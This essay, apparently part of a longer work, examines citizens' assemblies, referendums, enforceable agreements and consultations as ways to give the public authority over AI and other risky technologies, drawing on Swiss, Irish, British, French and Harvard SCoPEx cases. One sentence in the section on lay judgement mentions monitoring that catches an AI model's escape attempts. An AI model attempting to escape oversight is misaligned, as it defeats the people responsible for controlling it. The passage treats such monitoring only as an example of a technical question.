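A citizens' assembly hears evidence and debates it before making recommendations. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes one that met for four days in November 2025 at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. The organisers wrote to 7,000 random addresses in French-speaking Switzerland. Of the 734 people who answered a survey, 177 were willing and able to attend. A weighted lottery then picked 40 of them to resemble the population as closely as possible in age, sex, education and politics. The lottery reduced the share of graduates from 49 per cent of the volunteers to 38 per cent of the assembly, but it could not correct for the thousands of people who did not reply.

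After hearing from experts and two members of parliament, the participants chose five issues and wrote 20 proposals. They wanted a federal AI office, an independent audit body, a levy on providers that cause lasting job losses, and a label for human-made work. They also wanted long-term funding for AI research and named EPFL as a possible recipient. That recommendation is awkward because EPFL hosted the assembly, helped to pay for it and briefed the participants, although they rated the organisers as very neutral. On average, participants left with a more favourable view of AI. The organisers offered the proposals as material for future debate, and no public authority had to accept or answer them.

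In Ireland, a jury of 24 people considered AI in health care over the last months of 2024 and called for strong legislation, according to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025). A parliamentary committee has since twice recommended a full citizens' assembly on AI, first in a report covered by Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens' assembly on AI policy and ethics* and again in June 2026 (Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence*).

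Ireland has turned the advice of a citizens' assembly into law. In 2017 an assembly of 99 citizens, which could only advise, recommended legalising abortion. A parliamentary committee took up the proposal, and in 2018 two-thirds of voters approved the necessary change to the constitution in a binding referendum.

### Agreements that a community can enforce

A community that can delay a project can bargain for a contract. BHP's diamond mine in Canada's Northwest Territories, for example, came with agreements on jobs and payments for Indigenous groups. A separate agreement set up an independent agency to monitor the mine's environmental effects. The company funds the agency, but Indigenous governments appoint several of its directors. The other parties can sue if the company breaks a contract, whereas people living near a data centre usually cannot sue over a broken voluntary pledge.

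Hollywood's screenwriters won binding terms on AI in 2023, after a strike of almost five months. Under their contract, studios can neither require a writer to use AI nor use AI-generated text to reduce a writer's credit. The contract binds the studios, not AI developers, but it protects people whose work AI threatens. The writers could hold out for these terms because the studios needed scripts. A fisherman in Senegal has nothing an AI developer needs, so negotiation will not protect him from a global risk from AI.

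### Votes and laws

Referendums can give a say to people whose only bargaining power is their vote. In Switzerland, 100,000 signatures can force a national vote on changing the constitution. In 2005 about 56 per cent of voters approved a five-year ban on growing genetically modified crops, and parliament has extended it several times since. A ban on training advanced AI models could pass the same way, but developers would train them in other countries.

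*Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri, 2024) proposes the most detailed scheme for putting AI under public authority. Each country would write its own AI constitution, and developers would have to use it to train every frontier model used there. Participation is "hourglass-shaped", wide at the beginning and the end. First, schools and public campaigns explain the subject, and the public contributes ideas through hearings and online consultations. A small group of experts, officials and representatives then drafts the text, largely in private so that its members can compromise. Finally, the public debates the draft and ratifies it, in a referendum or through an elected body.

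An AI Court would work out what vague principles mean in practice. Suppose a bank's model turned down applicants from minority neighbourhoods more often than white applicants with similar finances. Someone could sue, and the ruling would be added to a public collection of precedents. Developers would train later models on these precedents, because constantly retraining models already in use would cost too much. Regulators could fine developers that didn't comply, or protect those that complied from some lawsuits. Independent auditors would test the models.

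Ratification would let the public reject a constitution, which neither Anthropic's trial nor OpenAI's did. But Abiri calls the scheme a thought experiment and assumes that the training method works. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how well their models followed a constitution, and auditors would need such a measure. A US court might also regard a compulsory constitution as forcing companies to speak. A constitution also would not settle whether anyone should build the model. The public could forbid a model to help with weapons and still have no say in whether a company builds one containing the knowledge to make them.

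Governments can also want fewer limits than a company does. In February 2026 the US Department of Defense demanded access to Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the department labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Abiri concludes that such questions should not depend on one chief executive's courage. That is reasonable, but the dispute is also a reason to give the decision to a legislature or the voters rather than to whichever department wants to use the model.

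### Asking before the decision: GM Nation

The British government sponsored a national debate called GM Nation in the summer of 2003, before deciding whether farmers could grow GM crops commercially. An independent board oversaw hundreds of meetings, and about 37,000 people returned questionnaires. More than half of the respondents said they never wanted to see GM crops grown in Britain.

Campaigners were keener than most people to take part, so the organisers also recruited 77 people who had not been involved in the issue. They met twice, with time in between to learn more. They were less hostile at first, and came to see more possible benefits in medicine and for poor countries, but they also grew more worried about the risks. An independent evaluation used a separate survey and found that outright opposition was less common among the general public than in the questionnaires.

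In March 2004 the government approved one GM maize in principle, with conditions, and opposed growing the GM beet and oilseed rape it had tested. It relied largely on field trials of the crops' effects on wildlife, and the results of those trials were published only after the debate ended. Bayer, which owned the maize, soon withdrew it, saying the conditions made it uneconomic. The objectors got the outcome they wanted, but it is hard to say how much the debate contributed.

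The government rightly consulted the public before it decided, but it did so before the main evidence was ready and never said how much weight the answers would carry. Many participants suspected that it had already made up its mind. Swiss voters also decided in advance, but they knew that a majority vote against the crops would stop them.

### Asking afterwards: the SCoPEx balloon

Harvard researchers planned the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx) to study particles that might cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight. The first step was to be a balloon flight over Kiruna in northern Sweden, in June 2021. The Keutsch Group, the laboratory in charge, said the flight would only test equipment and release no particles. It also promised not to fly unless an advisory committee formally recommended it.

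In late February 2021 the Saami Council, which represents the Indigenous Saami people, joined Swedish environmental groups in demanding that Harvard cancel the flight. The Saami Council's *Open letter requesting cancellation of plans for geoengineering related test flights* argues that the technology risks catastrophic consequences. About a month later, The Harvard Crimson reported, the Swedish Space Corporation, which was to launch the balloon, called off the flight in agreement with Harvard. According to the campaign site Geoengineering Monitor, the advisory committee announced plans for wider "listening-based engagement" in Sweden only after the cancellation. The Saami Council later petitioned Harvard to end the whole project. The researchers told the committee in late 2023 that they intended to suspend it, and the committee closed the following March (SCoPEx Advisory Committee, 2024).

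Harvard had taken more care than many companies would, with a committee that could delay a harmless flight. But Harvard had chosen the site and the contractor before this wider engagement in Sweden, so people there could only object to an existing plan. The researchers were also considering whether the balloon was safe, while the Saami Council was considering whether anyone should develop the technology at all. An AI developer that consults people only about the safety of its next release can expect the same misunderstanding.

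The Saami Council had no general veto over the flight, and succeeded because the company with the launch site listened. People in hotter countries, some of whom might want the research, had not elected the Council to speak for them. Public pressure was enough to stop the flight, whose team had an advisory committee. But in 2022 Make Sunsets, an American start-up with no such committee, released sulphur dioxide from balloons in Mexico without consulting the public. The Mexican government had to step in, and announced that it would ban such experiments.

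### Can lay people judge a technical risk?

An assembly of 40 people picked by lottery could decide how large a chance of disaster is worth taking after hearing rival experts, as a jury does in a trial, because that is a value judgement. It should not be asked technical questions, such as whether a monitoring program will catch 99 per cent of a model's escape attempts. Even on simpler questions, participants in the pilots for Anthropic's experiment submitted confused suggestions until the researchers screened people and gave examples.

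The evidence that lay people can set a level of acceptable risk well is encouraging but indirect. The 77 people in GM Nation could see benefits and dangers in the same technology, and OpenAI's grant teams found agreement on divisive subjects. Two of those teams also found that taking part made people more confident that the public could help guide AI, though this does not show that the public would do it well. The developers' trials were about a chatbot's answers, and none of the 20 Swiss proposals sets a level of acceptable risk, so lay people's ability to set one well remains to be tested.

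### A worldwide risk without a worldwide electorate

A lottery can select a fair sample of the world's population without a world election. In a group of 100 that matched the world's population, about 18 people would come from India and four from the United States. In 2021 organisers used a similar method to form a Global Assembly of 100 people on the climate, which presented a declaration at the UN summit in Glasgow. The negotiators there did not have to respond to it. Connected by Data has set out five options for citizens' assemblies on AI, including one that would review AI summits and scientific reports. For an assembly to do more than advise, governments would have to agree beforehand what its verdict would change.

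Countries will also reach different decisions. The European Union accepted this for GM crops in 2015, when it let each member state ban cultivation on its own territory, and more than half did so in all or part of their territory. A country could ban a chatbot in the same way, though Abiri doubts that small or poor countries could make large developers comply. A national ban also would not protect a country from a pandemic that AI helped cause elsewhere.

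Fallout from nuclear tests is a closer precedent, because it reached countries that had not agreed to them. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere. France and China refused to join and kept testing there for years, but fallout still dropped sharply. An agreement between the main producers of a danger can therefore protect everyone else, even if some countries stay out. Such an agreement would protect people less well from AI, because a single developer outside it could cause a catastrophe, whereas fallout builds up over many explosions.

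### Consultation as decoration

Even a public promise may not make a government follow the advice it asked for. In 2019 France's president, Emmanuel Macron, convened 150 citizens to propose climate policies and said he would pass their proposals on "without filter". The government later weakened or dropped many of them, and in 2021 the members rated its response about 3 out of 10.

The usual remedy is to set the terms in advance, with an independent organiser, a date before the decision, and a duty to answer each recommendation publicly. Ireland's abortion vote suggests that this works best when the advice leads to a decision that someone else has to carry out. The French members at least knew what Macron had promised them, so they could say publicly that the government had broken its word.

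A harder test is whether the advice ever made the organiser give up something it wanted very much. Anthropic's principle on disability rights and OpenAI's clarification on political content were real changes, but neither required that. A developer could pass this test by committing in advance to abide by an independent assembly's decision on whether its next large training run should go ahead.
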